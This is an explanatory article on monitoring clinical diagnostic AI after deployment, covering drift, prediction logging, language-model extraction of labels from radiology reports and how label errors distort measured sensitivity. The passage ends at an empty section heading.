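# Monitoring clinical AI after deployment with automated logging, expert review and alarm thresholds

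## Why deployed diagnostic models need monitoring, and how the parts fit together

Post-deployment monitoring of clinical AI means checking whether a diagnostic model still performs as well in hospital use as it did in testing. Such models take in medical images or other patient data and return a finding, such as a bleed on a head scan, a suspicious mass on a mammogram or a clot in a lung artery. Before sale, the manufacturer tests the product on a fixed collection of cases from particular patients and machines at a particular time. Hospitals then replace scanners, change whom they scan and install software updates. Any of these changes can shift the model's error rate while the radiologist's screen looks the same as before.

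In hybrid monitoring, software logs every prediction, compares it with the later clinical answer and raises an alarm when a statistic crosses a limit, while experts re-read a selection of the cases. Most of the published experience comes from radiology, whose professional bodies have begun to expect some form of monitoring. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists compares this monitoring to the MOT, the yearly roadworthiness test for British cars. The American College of Radiology approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI in the same year, according to DI Europe's *ACR Approves First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026).

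### The measures, on one example

Take a hospital that runs 2,000 head CT scans a month through an AI that looks for bleeding inside the skull. Five per cent of the patients, 100 people, have a bleed; that share is the prevalence. The month then looks like this:

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the scan | 90 (true positives) | 95 (false alarms) | 185 |
| AI does not flag it | 10 (misses) | 1,805 (true negatives) | 1,815 |
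| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the AI flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it leaves unflagged, here 1,805 of 1,900, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, and it is much lower, at 90 of 185, or 49%. Overall accuracy is close to useless here because a program that never flagged anything would get 95% of scans right, slightly more than the AI's 94.75%.

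Positive predictive value depends on prevalence as well as on the model:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If the hospital starts scanning many more minor head injuries and prevalence falls to 2%, the same AI with the same sensitivity and specificity produces 36 true positives and 98 false alarms. Nearly three in four flags are then wrong, and staff may well conclude that the software has broken. A real decline in performance can be much harder to notice. If prevalence stays at its original level but sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, the AI misses 20 bleeds a month instead of 10, and the monthly number of flags drops only from 185 to 175. The ten extra misses are spread over a month of shifts and a dozen radiologists, so probably nobody will notice them unless someone is counting.

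Most such models compute a score for each scan and flag the scan when the score exceeds a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. AUC does not depend on the cut-off, so a model can keep an excellent AUC even when its cut-off is poorly set.

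### What makes a deployed model worse

The performance figure from a manufacturer's test is only a starting estimate, even before anything changes. In the earlier studies collected in *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*, the sensitivity of one product that looks for unsuspected lung clots ranged from 82.5% at one hospital to 95.5% at another. Performance can also vary over time, which is mainly what monitoring is meant to detect. The best-documented cause of this is a change in the imaging equipment.

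The Royal College of Radiologists retells a breast-screening case in which a routine software upgrade to the mammography machines tripled the AI's recall rate, the share of women it would call back for further tests. The upgrade had changed the images but not the AI, and the remedy was a new cut-off for the new software version. In the head CT example, an upgrade that lowered specificity from 95% to 85% would also triple the false alarms, from 95 to 285 a month. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, simulated an update that only sharpened the images, and the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted immediately.

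An update does not always make a model perform worse, though. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* (2025) compared models that judge breast lesions from shear wave elastography, an ultrasound technique that measures tissue stiffness. On data from the newer imaging software, two of the models did better (one AUC rose from 0.872 to 0.934) and a third did worse (its AUC fell from 0.894 to 0.847). So a hospital that knows its software has changed cannot tell from that alone whether its model has become better or worse. Such changes are not rare. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026), which covers 498 machines in the UK, found that image-processing versions and settings varied between sites and that software versions changed over time. The audit did not measure AI performance, so it shows that problems could arise but not how often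 they do.

Sometimes a cut-off is applied to patients years after the data used to set it were collected. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography AI silently at 12 London screening sites in 2023, with no effect on care. They had chosen the cut-off on data from 2016. In the two screening services, the AI's recall rate was 11.3% and 12.3%, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The AUC was still 0.98, as in the older data, so the model ranked the women equally well but flagged too many of them. After about two weeks the team adjusted the cut-off, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The recall rate alone was enough to spot the problem, but the discrepancy was very large. Kelly and colleagues also saw marked swings from week to week and warn that these make drift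 hard to detect where disease is rare.

The AI's own software changes too. The Royal College of Radiologists describes an update to a tool that measures lung nodules on chest CT. When a department ran the same scans through the old and new versions, the nodule counts differed in 80% of cases, and the measured sizes differed enough to alter the follow-up plan in about 20% of patients.

Faults in the data feed are another cause. *RAISE* (Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023), a proposal for safety checks over the whole life of a radiology AI product, lists scans in an unsupported format and high-resolution images that exhaust the computer's memory. The model may work as well as before but not receive the right images. Changed clinical definitions are the least documented cause. A new guideline can make a previously correct answer wrong, but the literature tends to offer this as an illustration,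 without a documented case from a deployed product.

### Three kinds of drift

Drift is the general term for such changes over time. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) classifies drift by what changes and what stays fixed. Here, X is the data the model receives, and Y is whether the patient has the disease.

- **Covariate shift**: the mix of inputs, P(X), changes, while the chance of disease given a particular input, P(Y|X), does not. A hospital deploys a model on younger patients than those in its training data. Accuracy can still fall, because the model had few such patients to learn from.
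- **Label shift**: the frequency of disease, P(Y), changes, while diseased and healthy patients each look as they did before. An outbreak is the standard example. Sensitivity and specificity then stay put and positive predictive value moves, as in the arithmetic above. ("Label" here means the disease itself, whatever the records say about it.)
- **Concept shift**: P(Y|X) changes, so that the same input now calls for a different answer. Suppose the head CT department decides that old, resolving blood collections count as bleeds. The scans look exactly as they did last month, and no inspection of the images alone would reveal the problem.

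A real event can fit more than one of these categories. A new scanner changes the inputs, and it may also change which pixel patterns go with disease. The mammography upgrade altered a whole stream of images practically overnight, although Guan and colleagues treat drift as typically gradual and attribute sudden failure only to abnormal inputs such as an unreadable image. Guan and colleagues also describe a slower problem in models that output probabilities. Over nine years, seven models of acute kidney injury continued to rank patients about as well as before, but their predicted risks diverged from the observed ones.

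### Where "91% of models degrade" comes from

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) reported degradation in 91% of 128 pairs of model and dataset, a figure that is often repeated. They tested four standard types of model on 32 datasets. In each run, they picked a random date, trained a model on the year of data before it, tested the model at a random later date, and divided the later error by the error at training time. They repeated this many thousands of times to plot error against the model's age.

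None of the 32 datasets involves a diagnosis. Fifteen concern flight delays at US airports, eleven the closing prices of shares, four waiting times at outpatient facilities and two the weather in Basel. The models (ridge regression, random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network) all predict a number from a table of variables, whereas a typical imaging product classifies images. The paper gives no numerical cut-off for the degradation counted in the 91% figure. The team deliberately left out data with abrupt changes, so the results don't cover events like a scanner upgrade. The 91% figure is not an estimate for clinical products and could be too high or too low for them.

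On the same dataset, the neural network stayed accurate for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while the ridge regression held steady. Other models performed well even when their data visibly drifted. If the same holds for diagnostic AI, which is plausible but unproven, monitoring only the input data will raise some false alarms and miss some real failures.

### From prediction to decision

At the example hospital, the AI scores a head CT at two in the morning, and the monitoring software logs the score, the flag, the scanner and the version of the AI. Some hours later a radiologist signs the report. A label extractor, nowadays usually a large language model, turns the report's free text into "bleed" or "no bleed". This answer is the reference label, which stands in for the ground truth, the patient's actual condition, because nobody knows that with certainty. The Royal College of Radiologists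 prefers to take the reference label from pathology or the final outcome, but accepts the report or follow-up imaging as a substitute. Better answers tend to arrive later. Kelly and colleagues, for example, followed women for 39 months to count the cancers that screening had missed. The wait between prediction and reference label is called the label delay.

The software then compares the two answers. If the radiologists were always right, the month would yield 105 discordant cases (10 misses and 95 false alarms), or 5.25% of all scans. Experts re-read these to decide who was correct, a step called adjudication. But radiologists overlook bleeds too. If they overlook three of the ten that the AI missed, the log will show only seven misses, the three patients will be counted among the agreed negatives, and the computed sensitivity will be 90 out of 97, or 93%, instead of the true 90%. Reviewers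 can find these shared misses only by also reading cases on which the AI and radiologist agreed. A random audit, which selects cases by chance, serves that purpose.

The software uses the comparisons and reviews to compute a statistic for each week or month, then plots it on a control chart, a graph with limits drawn in. The alarm threshold is the value at which a person must investigate. The Royal College of Radiologists gives a hypothetical example in which disagreement over collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% across two audit rounds. It suggests a targeted review of the affected cases and closer monitoring until someone finds the cause.

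In *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology*, Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues (2026) give an example that follows a fault from detection to correction. They track how far an AI's outputs on one scanner have moved from their starting pattern. A software update comes in week 6, and the measure crosses its threshold in week 7. Staff trace the fault to image preparation, pause the AI and roll back the change in week 8. By week 10 the measure is back to normal. Because the measure is a label-free signal, which needs no reference labels, staff do not have to wait for any reports.

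### Two different humans "in the loop"

Writers on clinical AI use "human in the loop" for two roles, and Cardoso and colleagues use it for both in one paper. One is the clinician who handles a particular patient and receives the cases the model is uncertain about. The other is an expert who checks a percentage of the outputs to learn how well the model is performing.

In a validation exercise at Radiology Partners, a large US practice, people both corrected individual AI outputs and measured overall error rates. *Technological Innovation & Considerations for Post Market Performance Monitoring in Radiology* (Kottler, 2024) presented the exercise to an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The AI drafted the summary section of radiology reports, and radiologists edited the drafts before signing. For 3,000 randomly selected reports, a language model compared the draft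 with the final version, and a panel of radiologists judged the results. Clinically significant errors were 4.8% in the drafts and 1.0% after editing. Editing protected individual patients, but the radiologists doing it could not have known either percentage. Those figures came from the panel's review, which took place after the reports had gone out.

A hospital where a radiologist reviews every AI result has a safeguard but does not yet have monitoring. Review and monitoring are also hard to separate, because the clinician's report usually becomes the reference label for judging the AI. If the AI influences the clinician, it also influences that label.

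### Why one check is not enough

The same slides describe a scheme for continuous monitoring with four checks, each comparing the AI's output with something different. Kottler intended it for report-drafting AI, but it also applies to image-reading models.

| The AI's output against | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports | Runs continuously and at scale | Reports contain errors; slow results where volume or prevalence is low |
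| Consensus of experts | Accurate; can expose over-reliance on the AI | Intermittent and expensive |
| Other AI models | Needs no report; runs at scale | May not detect drift without retraining; costly and technically hard |
| The training data (do new inputs still resemble it?) | Runs at scale; can warn the user | May not track accuracy; needs access to the training data |

In the head CT service, these methods would detect different problems. After a scanner upgrade, the comparison with training data could detect a change within days, but, as with the elastography models, it would not show whether accuracy had risen or fallen. If the department redefined what counts as a bleed, that comparison would miss the change, and the results of a second AI trained on the old definition would still match those of the first. The radiologists' reports would reveal the change because radiologists follow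 the new definition. The hospital needs its experts to find bleeds that both the AI and the reporting radiologist missed, but a panel that meets every quarter might learn of the scanner upgrade three months late.

A hospital's size also affects which monitoring methods are practical. A small hospital with 100 head CTs a month and the same prevalence has five bleeds, so one additional miss lowers its monthly sensitivity by 20 percentage points. Comparison with reports would take many months to produce a useful result there. Kottler lists two other options that might suit such a hospital. One is to re-run a fixed set of test cases, which can include rare findings but will not detect a change in the hospital's own patients unless someone updates the set. The other is to collect feedback from users, which is fast but comes only from those who choose to complain. She leaves each hospital to choose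 a combination based on the model and the harm it could do.

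## Logging predictions and extracting reference labels from clinical records

Comparing the AI with clinicians requires both a log of the AI's predictions and a set of reference labels, which usually come from radiologists' reports. A fault in either record can look exactly like a fault in the AI.

### What one log entry holds

Hospitals send AI results and reports to Assess-AI, a registry run by the American College of Radiology (ACR), to compare their figures with those of similar sites. *Assess-AI Ingest Specification* (Bialecki, 2024) lists ten items that every result must contain: a patient identifier, the accession number (the hospital's serial number for one imaging examination), the date of the scan, the date of the AI's run, the name of the finding, the AI's answer, and the AI's manufacturer, model, software version and hosting platform. Details of the scanner come separately, from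 the technical header that accompanies the images.

A hospital that monitors its own AI needs somewhat more. For the head CT that the example hospital's AI scored at two in the morning, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Accession number | 20417 | Links the prediction to the report |
| Time of scan, prediction and signed report | 02:04, 02:09, 07:40 | Places the case in a week; shows whether the radiologist could have seen the AI's answer |
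| AI product and software version | Version 3.2 | Separates results before and after an update |
| Score and cut-off | 0.41, cut-off 0.50 | Allows a later check of the cut-off |
| Processing status | Completed | Counts the scans that the AI could not process |
| Scanner, scanner software, site | Scanner 2, emergency department | Locates a fault |
| Patient's age and sex | 71, female | Allows comparison between groups |
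| Reference label, source and date | Bleed, final report, same day | Gives the answer to compare with |
| Label extractor, version and prompt | Extractor 1.4, prompt 6 | Separates changes in the labels from changes in the AI |

ACR's ten items do not include the cut-off or the processing status, and the AI's answer can be just "present" or "absent". With only these labels, a hospital cannot tell whether a model ranks patients badly or ranks them well but has a poor cut-off. Kelly and colleagues could tell the difference in the London breast-screening services because they had the scores.

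Failed runs matter because a scan without a prediction usually drops out of the statistics. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools for the detection* cites work by Del Gaizo and colleagues in which a product failed to process 5.5% of the scans that contained a haemorrhage. At the example hospital, that rate would leave five or six of the month's 100 bleeds without a prediction. An AI that caught 90% of the rest would flag about 85 of the 100, but the sensitivity calculated from the log would still be 90% because the log contains only completed runs.

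### Matching the prediction to the report

Monitoring software normally matches AI predictions to radiology reports by accession number, which is simple when each number has one prediction and one report. But a trauma patient may have head and neck scans under separate numbers and a single combined report. If the AI runs twice on the same scan, perhaps after a crash, the hospital has to decide which prediction to use. A trainee's preliminary report can also differ from the version a senior radiologist signs. ACR's registry accepts only reports marked as final.

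ACR's *Assess AI Report User Guide* describes a list of AI results that arrived without a matching report or scanner data, and a hospital should check such a list regularly. A few reports missing at random do little harm, but if one site's reports stop arriving, the totals will leave out that site's errors. ACR asks participants to submit data for all eligible patients, with an option to exclude international ones. Its software replaces patient and accession numbers with codes before the data leave the hospital. Only the hospital can reverse the codes to trace a discordant case back to a patient.

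### Where a reference label can come from

The sources differ in how soon they arrive and in how far a hospital can trust them.

| Source | Usual delay | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology report | Hours | Nearly every scan has one | Repeats the radiologist's misses; the wording may be vague |
| Discharge code | Days to weeks | Already in a fixed format | Describes the whole hospital stay, and coders often assign it for billing |
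| Pathology | Days to weeks | Strong evidence for tumours | Exists only for patients who had tissue removed |
| Clinical follow-up | Weeks to years | Can reveal disease that everybody overlooked | Patients move away; new disease can begin after the scan |
| Expert panel | Whenever the experts meet | Does not rely on the original report alone | Too expensive for more than a small share of scans |

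Using pathology results as reference labels creates a selection problem. In breast screening, a woman usually has a biopsy because a reader or the AI found something suspicious. Cancers that both miss are not biopsied, so a hospital that calculates sensitivity from biopsies alone will overestimate it. Follow-up can correct this, but it takes years. For a bleed inside the skull, there is usually no tissue to examine.

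A discharge code may describe a condition that developed after the scan. For example, a patient with a clean scan on Monday may bleed on Thursday and leave hospital with a code for haemorrhage. A program that matched this code to Monday's scan would wrongly count the AI's negative result as a miss.

Research teams often have experts re-read the scans. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Real world validation of an AI-based CT hemorrhage detection tool*, determined the reference labels for 527 consecutive head CTs by repeated expert consensus. Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, covered 2,960 by combining the original report with one further radiologist's reading. The example hospital performs nearly that many head CTs in six weeks, so continuous monitoring of every case has to rely on the original report,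 which is written in prose.

### From free text to a label

Hospitals have long extracted labels from reports by manual chart review or with keyword rules, and *Who labels best?* describes both methods as still common. Keyword rules handle double negatives, synonyms and phrases such as "possible pneumonia" poorly. Large language models handle varied wording better, and a hospital can adapt one to label a new finding by rewriting its prompt.

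*A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, called RADAR, which monitors a commercial bleed detector from Viz.ai across 14 hospitals. After the detector processes a head CT, it sends a yes-or-no message to a receiver, which adds a row to a database. Once a day, a script fetches the radiologists' reports and extracts the impression, a short summary of the radiologist's main conclusions. The script adds a fixed prompt instructing a language model to determine whether the text describes an acute bleed inside the skull, with examples of the five subtypes. The model must reply either "true" with the subtype or "false".

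Eight open-source models of different sizes, all running on local computers, answer the same question about each report. The system forms a consensus when four or more agree. The team also ran GPT-4o, in a version that meets US patient-privacy rules, as a ninth model. The system uses a vote because the models' answers differ a good deal. In *RADAR (Real-time AI Data Assessment and Reporting)*, Flanders, Lakhani and colleagues used five models in an earlier version, with Cohen's kappa for agreement between them ranging from 0.14 to 0.78 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce).

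The later study began with 29,825 head CTs. The team removed 45 with no report or impression and 14 on which GPT-4o failed, leaving 29,766. The detector had flagged 1,469 of these, or 4.9%. The team did not record how many scans the detector had failed to process.

Two radiologists then read 1,726 of the impressions. They judged 236 (14%) too ambiguous or incomplete to classify, for instance because the only finding given was no change since the last scan. On the other 1,490, the best models were Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and GPT-4o, each with an AUC of 0.78. Since the models output only yes or no, this AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Llama had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 72%, compared with 75% and 81% for GPT-4o. The eight-model vote had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 37%. If that specificity held for all reports, the vote would label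 63% of negative reports positive, too many for it to be useful as an extractor.

### Why a similar study found almost no errors

In *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to extract the same finding, intracranial hemorrhage, at 37 US radiology practices. Aidoc's detector had analyzed 332,809 head CTs from these practices and flagged 13,569. Radiologists checked 200 randomly chosen cases and found that GPT-4 Turbo was right in 199. Carey, in *Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring*, reports 120 correct positives, 79 correct negatives and one miss.

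Part of the difference may be real. Rohren and colleagues refined their prompt on more than 1,000 reports. RADAR's prompt used the term "intracranial" without explaining it, and the models often counted swellings and blood collections on the scalp as bleeds inside the skull. But the two teams also checked very different cases. *Monitoring AI in Intracranial Haemorrhage Detection*, a summary of the Rohren study, reports that all 200 cases came from scans the AI had flagged. Flanders and colleagues reviewed every case in which the detector and the eight-model vote disagreed, but only a small sample of the rest.

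Consider what this does to an extractor at the example hospital. Suppose that it recognises 95% of the reports that describe a bleed and 99% of those that do not, that its errors have nothing to do with the AI's, and, for now, that the radiologists are always right. Among 2,000 reports it will overlook 5 bleeds and invent 19. Its measured accuracy then depends on which reports somebody checks:

| Reports checked | Number | Extractor errors | Accuracy |
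|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,000 | 24 | 98.8% |
| AI flagged the scan | 185 | 5.5 | 97% |
| AI and label disagree | 126 | 22.6 | 82% |
| AI did not flag the scan, label says "bleed" | 27.6 | 18.1 | 34% |

When the AI is right and the extractor is wrong, the two disagree, so a review of disagreements includes nearly all the extractor's errors but almost none of its correct labels. The last row is the worst because the AI misses few bleeds, while the extractor can wrongly report one on any of the 1,805 scans that the AI correctly left unflagged.

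RADAR's review probably consisted largely of cases where the detector and the eight-model vote disagreed. The detector's published positive predictive value and sensitivity against the vote imply about 1,660 disagreements, which would leave fewer than 100 agreed cases among the 1,726 reviewed. In roughly 1,280 of the disagreements, the detector had not flagged the scan. The vote was wrong on about 520 of the 1,490 clear reports in the review. If it was right on nearly all the unreviewed reports, its overall accuracy was about 98%, but the review included too few agreed cases to confirm that. Ambiguous reports are probably also less common across all scans than in this sample, where they made up 14%, because vague wording makes disagreement more likely.

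The sample also makes it harder to judge whether voting helps. Flanders and colleagues conclude that an ensemble is more reliable than a single model, yet on the hand-read reports the eight-model vote did worse than Llama 3.3 or GPT-4o alone. That comparison is biased against the vote, because the vote's disagreements with the detector determined which reports the reviewers read. The evidence offered for the ensembles is that the detector's results correlated more closely with their labels than with GPT-4o's. This is weak too, because labels copied from the detector's output would correlate perfectly even if they were wrong. Settling the question would require running all the extractors on one random sample of reports.

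The detector's measured performance depends on which models extract the reference labels. On the same 29,766 scans, its sensitivity ranged from 46% to 53% and its positive predictive value from 59% to 74%. Those rates imply between about 1,700 and 2,360 positive reports. Extraction errors explain only part of the low sensitivity. A rough reconstruction that uses the radiologists' own reading of the reports, excluding ambiguous ones, puts sensitivity a little above 60%. The radiologists could also see the detector's results when they dictated the reports, which is a separate source of bias.

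### What flagged scans cannot reveal

A sample like that of Rohren and colleagues can be used to estimate the AI's positive predictive value. The extractor confirmed 120 of the AI's flags as bleeds. Among the rest, the reviewers found 71 false alarms and seven bleeds that the reporting radiologist had missed. About 64% of the flags were therefore correct, compared with 60% using the extracted labels alone.

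The 200 sampled cases cannot be used to estimate the AI's sensitivity, because the AI had flagged all of them. Any bleeds it missed would be among the 319,240 unflagged scans. The radiologists' reported sensitivity of 93.6% has a similar limit, because it covers only bleeds that the AI had already found.

The extractor's accuracy is less certain than 199 out of 200 suggests. Bleeds that an AI flags may well be larger than those it misses, and radiologists may describe them more plainly. The extractor received only the impression section of each report, and its one error concerned an ageing fluid collection at the edge of the brain that the radiologist had described in another section. It made no errors on the 79 negative reports, but its false-positive rate could still be nearly 4% (as a rule of thumb, three divided by the number of cases). Where only 4% or 5% of patients have a bleed, a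 rate that high would produce almost as many false positives as true ones.

### Reports that do not give a clear answer

An extractor that can only output yes or no will also label the reports that human readers find undecidable. ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* give an example prompt that permits only "positive" or "negative". They call the resulting label a "surrogate ground truth" because a language model inferred it and no radiologist annotated it.

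Mahyoub (2025), in *Extracting Pulmonary Embolism Diagnoses From Radiology Impressions Using GPT-4o*, shows how such wording leads to errors. Virtua Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, used the extractor daily to search radiology reports for clots in the lung arteries. In a check of 100 positive and 100 negative reports, it identified all the positives but mislabeled about 6% of the negatives as positive. In two of the three errors that Mahyoub discusses, the radiologist had hedged, writing that an uneven density "could represent" a clot in one report and that a small clot was "questionable" in the other. In the third, the radiologist attributed the finding to old clots and wrote that there was no convincing sign of a new one.

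Mahyoub argues that drawing a clinician's attention to borderline cases is useful, and a few extra positives do little harm for that purpose, but they seriously distort monitoring results. In a random sample of 1,000 reports from the same hospitals, 36 were positive. If the 6% error rate held for the other 964, the extractor would produce 58 false positive labels and 36 true ones, and most of the AI's apparent misses would be clots that no radiologist had reported.

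One remedy is a written rule for doubtful findings. Alwakeel, Buck and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Clinical Abstraction in Pulmonary Embolism Registries*, coded uncertain findings as absent, in line with the registry they were working for. Such a rule makes labels consistent, but an AI that correctly flags a clot the radiologist called "possible" is then counted as raising a false alarm. The other option is a third label for uncertain findings. *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025) had GPT-4o mark uncertainty in reports on arm and shoulder X-rays, and 98.6% of 61,488 labels were correct. The team then trained image classifiers on the labels, and its treatment of the uncertain cases hardly affected the classifiers' performance. This may not hold in monitoring, where uncertain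 cases could make up a large share of a small number of positives. A hospital can at least compute its statistics twice, counting uncertain reports first as positive and then as negative.

Alwakeel and colleagues also tested a way to find doubtful labels automatically. Two models labelled each report for a list of findings, and a person reviewed only the labels on which they differed. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama and Microsoft's smaller Phi-4, fewer than 4% of labels needed review, but 17% to 26% of reports contained at least one of them. When the models agreed that a clot was present, they were right at least 95% of the time. The method misses mistakes that both models make, such as RADAR's error with scalp swellings. Llama took about two minutes per report, slightly longer than a human reader.

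A label extractor cannot correct an error in a report, and a hospital cannot count on a language model to notice one. Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) report such failures in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*.

### How label errors distort the AI's measured performance

The extractor with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity sounds good enough for the example hospital. Its labels sort the month's 2,000 scans as follows:

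| | Label "bleed" | Label "no bleed" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the scan | 86.45 | 98.55 | 185 |
| AI does not flag it | 27.55 | 1,787.45 | 1,815 |
| Total | 114 | 1,886 | 2,000 |

(The fractions are long-run averages.) The first cell contains 85.5 of the 90 bleeds that the AI found, plus about one false alarm that the extractor also labelled a bleed. The AI's sensitivity therefore appears to be 86.45 out of 114, or 76%, when it is really 90%. Its apparent specificity is 1,787.45 out of 1,886, or 94.8%, close to the true 95%. Nearly all the error comes from the 19 healthy patients whom the extractor mislabelled as having bleeds. They are only 1% of the 1,900 healthy patients, but they add 19 false bleeds to a group with just 100 real ones. The AI correctly leaves about 18 of them unflagged, and each is counted as a miss.

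In general, with p for prevalence, Se and Sp for the AI's sensitivity and specificity, and LSe and LSp for the extractor's:

Apparent sensitivity = [p × Se × LSe + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × (1 − LSp)] / [p × LSe + (1 − p) × (1 − LSp)]

Apparent specificity = [(1 − p) × Sp × LSp + p × (1 − Se) × (1 − LSe)] / [(1 − p) × LSp + p × (1 − LSe)]

Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, explored the same relationship by simulating 10,000 patients at a time. At 10% prevalence, a perfect AI appeared to have a sensitivity of only 53% when the extractor's specificity was 90%. (The abstract gives that figure for a specificity of 95%, for which the formula gives 69%.) At 90% prevalence, bleeds that the extractor missed instead lowered the AI's apparent specificity. Chavoshi and colleagues conclude that prompts for rare findings should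 prioritize high specificity, even if the extractor then misses a few true positives.

The formula assumes that the AI and the extractor err independently, which is doubtful. A faint bleed is hard for the AI to detect, and a radiologist may well describe it in hedged words that the extractor misreads. If the five bleeds the extractor overlooked were all among the ten the AI missed, and the 19 it falsely reported were all on scans where the AI also raised a false alarm, the AI would appear to have a sensitivity of 96%. If the overlooked bleeds were all ones the AI detected, and the falsely reported ones were all on scans the AI correctly cleared, its sensitivity would appear to be 75%. In the simulations by Chavoshi and colleagues, the gap between these extremes reached 37 percentage points for an AI with 95% sensitivity and specificity at 10% prevalence.

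### Correcting for known error rates

If a hospital knows how often its extractor errs, and the errors are independent of the AI's, it can work backwards to the true sensitivity. Let N be the number of scans, F the number the AI flagged, L the number with a positive label, and B the number with both:

Corrected sensitivity = [B − (1 − LSp) × F] / [L − (1 − LSp) × N]

For the example month, this is (86.45 − 1.85) / (114 − 20) = 84.6 / 94 = 90%. The extractor's sensitivity cancels out, so the hospital needs to know only the extractor's specificity.

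However, the correction requires a very precise estimate of the extractor's specificity. If the hospital took the specificity to be 99.5%, the same counts would give a corrected sensitivity of 82%. At 98%, they would give 112%, which is impossible. If staff checked 200 negative reports and found two errors, they would estimate the specificity at 99%, but the data would be compatible with anything from about 96.4% to 99.9%. For rare diseases, it will often be easier to have a person read every report with a positive label, about 114 a month here, and remove the false bleed labels. Of the 95 labels left, 85.5 would belong to scans that the AI flagged, which brings the sensitivity estimate back to 90%.

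### An early use at Emory

In *Beyond FDA Clearance*, Dapamede, Khosravi and colleagues used report-based labels to evaluate two commercial products at Emory University on scans from April to October 2023. They extracted the labels with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, having checked the method on 500 hand-labelled reports. For lung clots, its sensitivity and specificity both rounded to 1.0. For bleeds, its sensitivity was 93% and its specificity was 1.0.

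| | Sensitivity at Emory | Sensitivity at FDA clearance | Specificity at Emory | Specificity at FDA clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung clots (8,966 scans) | 80.3% | 93.0% | 98.0% | 93.7% |
| Bleeds (14,637 scans) | 92.2% | 93.6% | 90.3% | 92.3% |

The bleed detector performed about as it had in the manufacturer's test. The extractor used to produce the reference labels missed some bleeds but apparently produced very few false positives. If its errors were independent of the detector's, they would not bias the detector's measured sensitivity.

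The clot detector's sensitivity was nearly 13 points lower than at clearance, far outside the margins of error. Label error could produce such a gap. If one scan in ten showed a clot, an extractor that wrongly called about 2% of the negative reports positive would make a true sensitivity of 93% appear to be 80%. The check on 500 reports makes an error rate that high unlikely, so most of the gap is probably genuine. Specificity was higher than at clearance, so a stricter cut-off could explain the gap without any deterioration in the model. A different mix of patients could have a similar effect. Both products had their lowest sensitivity in outpatients, at 77.5% for clots and 87.4% for bleeds, but with wide margins of error.

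Overall agreement, like overall accuracy, can hide these problems when disease is rare. In *Monitoring AI Performance After Deployment*, Maehara, Guyant and colleagues compared another clot detector's results with extracted labels on 23,319 CT scans and found 98.8% agreement. The detector flagged only 368 scans, so a program that never flagged anything would have reached at least 97%. The positive predictive value was more informative. It was 85% on scans that doctors had ordered to look for clots and 50% on scans done for other reasons.

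### When the labels change and the AI does not

A constant error in the labels distorts apparent sensitivity but need not hide a change over time. If the example AI's true sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, its apparent sensitivity would fall from 76% to 67%.

But the size of the error depends on prevalence. If prevalence fell from 5% to 2%, apparent sensitivity would drop from 76% to 61% even if the AI and the extractor performed as well as before. That false decline is larger than the real one. A hospital that plots sensitivity from extracted labels should therefore also plot the share of labels that are positive.

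The extractor can change as well. In tests by Alwakeel and colleagues, moving from Llama 3.0 to Llama 3.1, both with 8 billion parameters, raised average accuracy from 83% to 91%. Such an update would shift a hospital's figures for its AI even if the AI itself had not changed. The hospital can separate this effect from a real change in the AI's performance by running the old and new extractors on the same month of reports before it switches.

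## How clinicians' use of the AI distorts the comparison

Even a perfect label extractor can only reproduce what the radiologist wrote, and the radiologist has often seen the AI's answer before signing the report. A radiologist who relies on the AI will agree with it more often, which makes the AI look better than it is. The radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* fairly commonly checked a product by comparing its results with reports, though many had done so only in a first evaluation.

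Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, distinguish incorporation bias, in which the test under study is part of the reference standard, from diagnostic review bias, in which the person who decides the reference answer knows the test's result. A report dictated with the AI's answer on the screen has elements of both, and Flanders and colleagues, whose radiologists worked this way, call it incorporation bias. Incorporation bias also occurs in its strict form. A commentary, *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, criticises an evaluation of AI for dog and cat X-rays in which a panel's majority opinion defined the correct answer and the AI had a vote.

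### The bias in numbers

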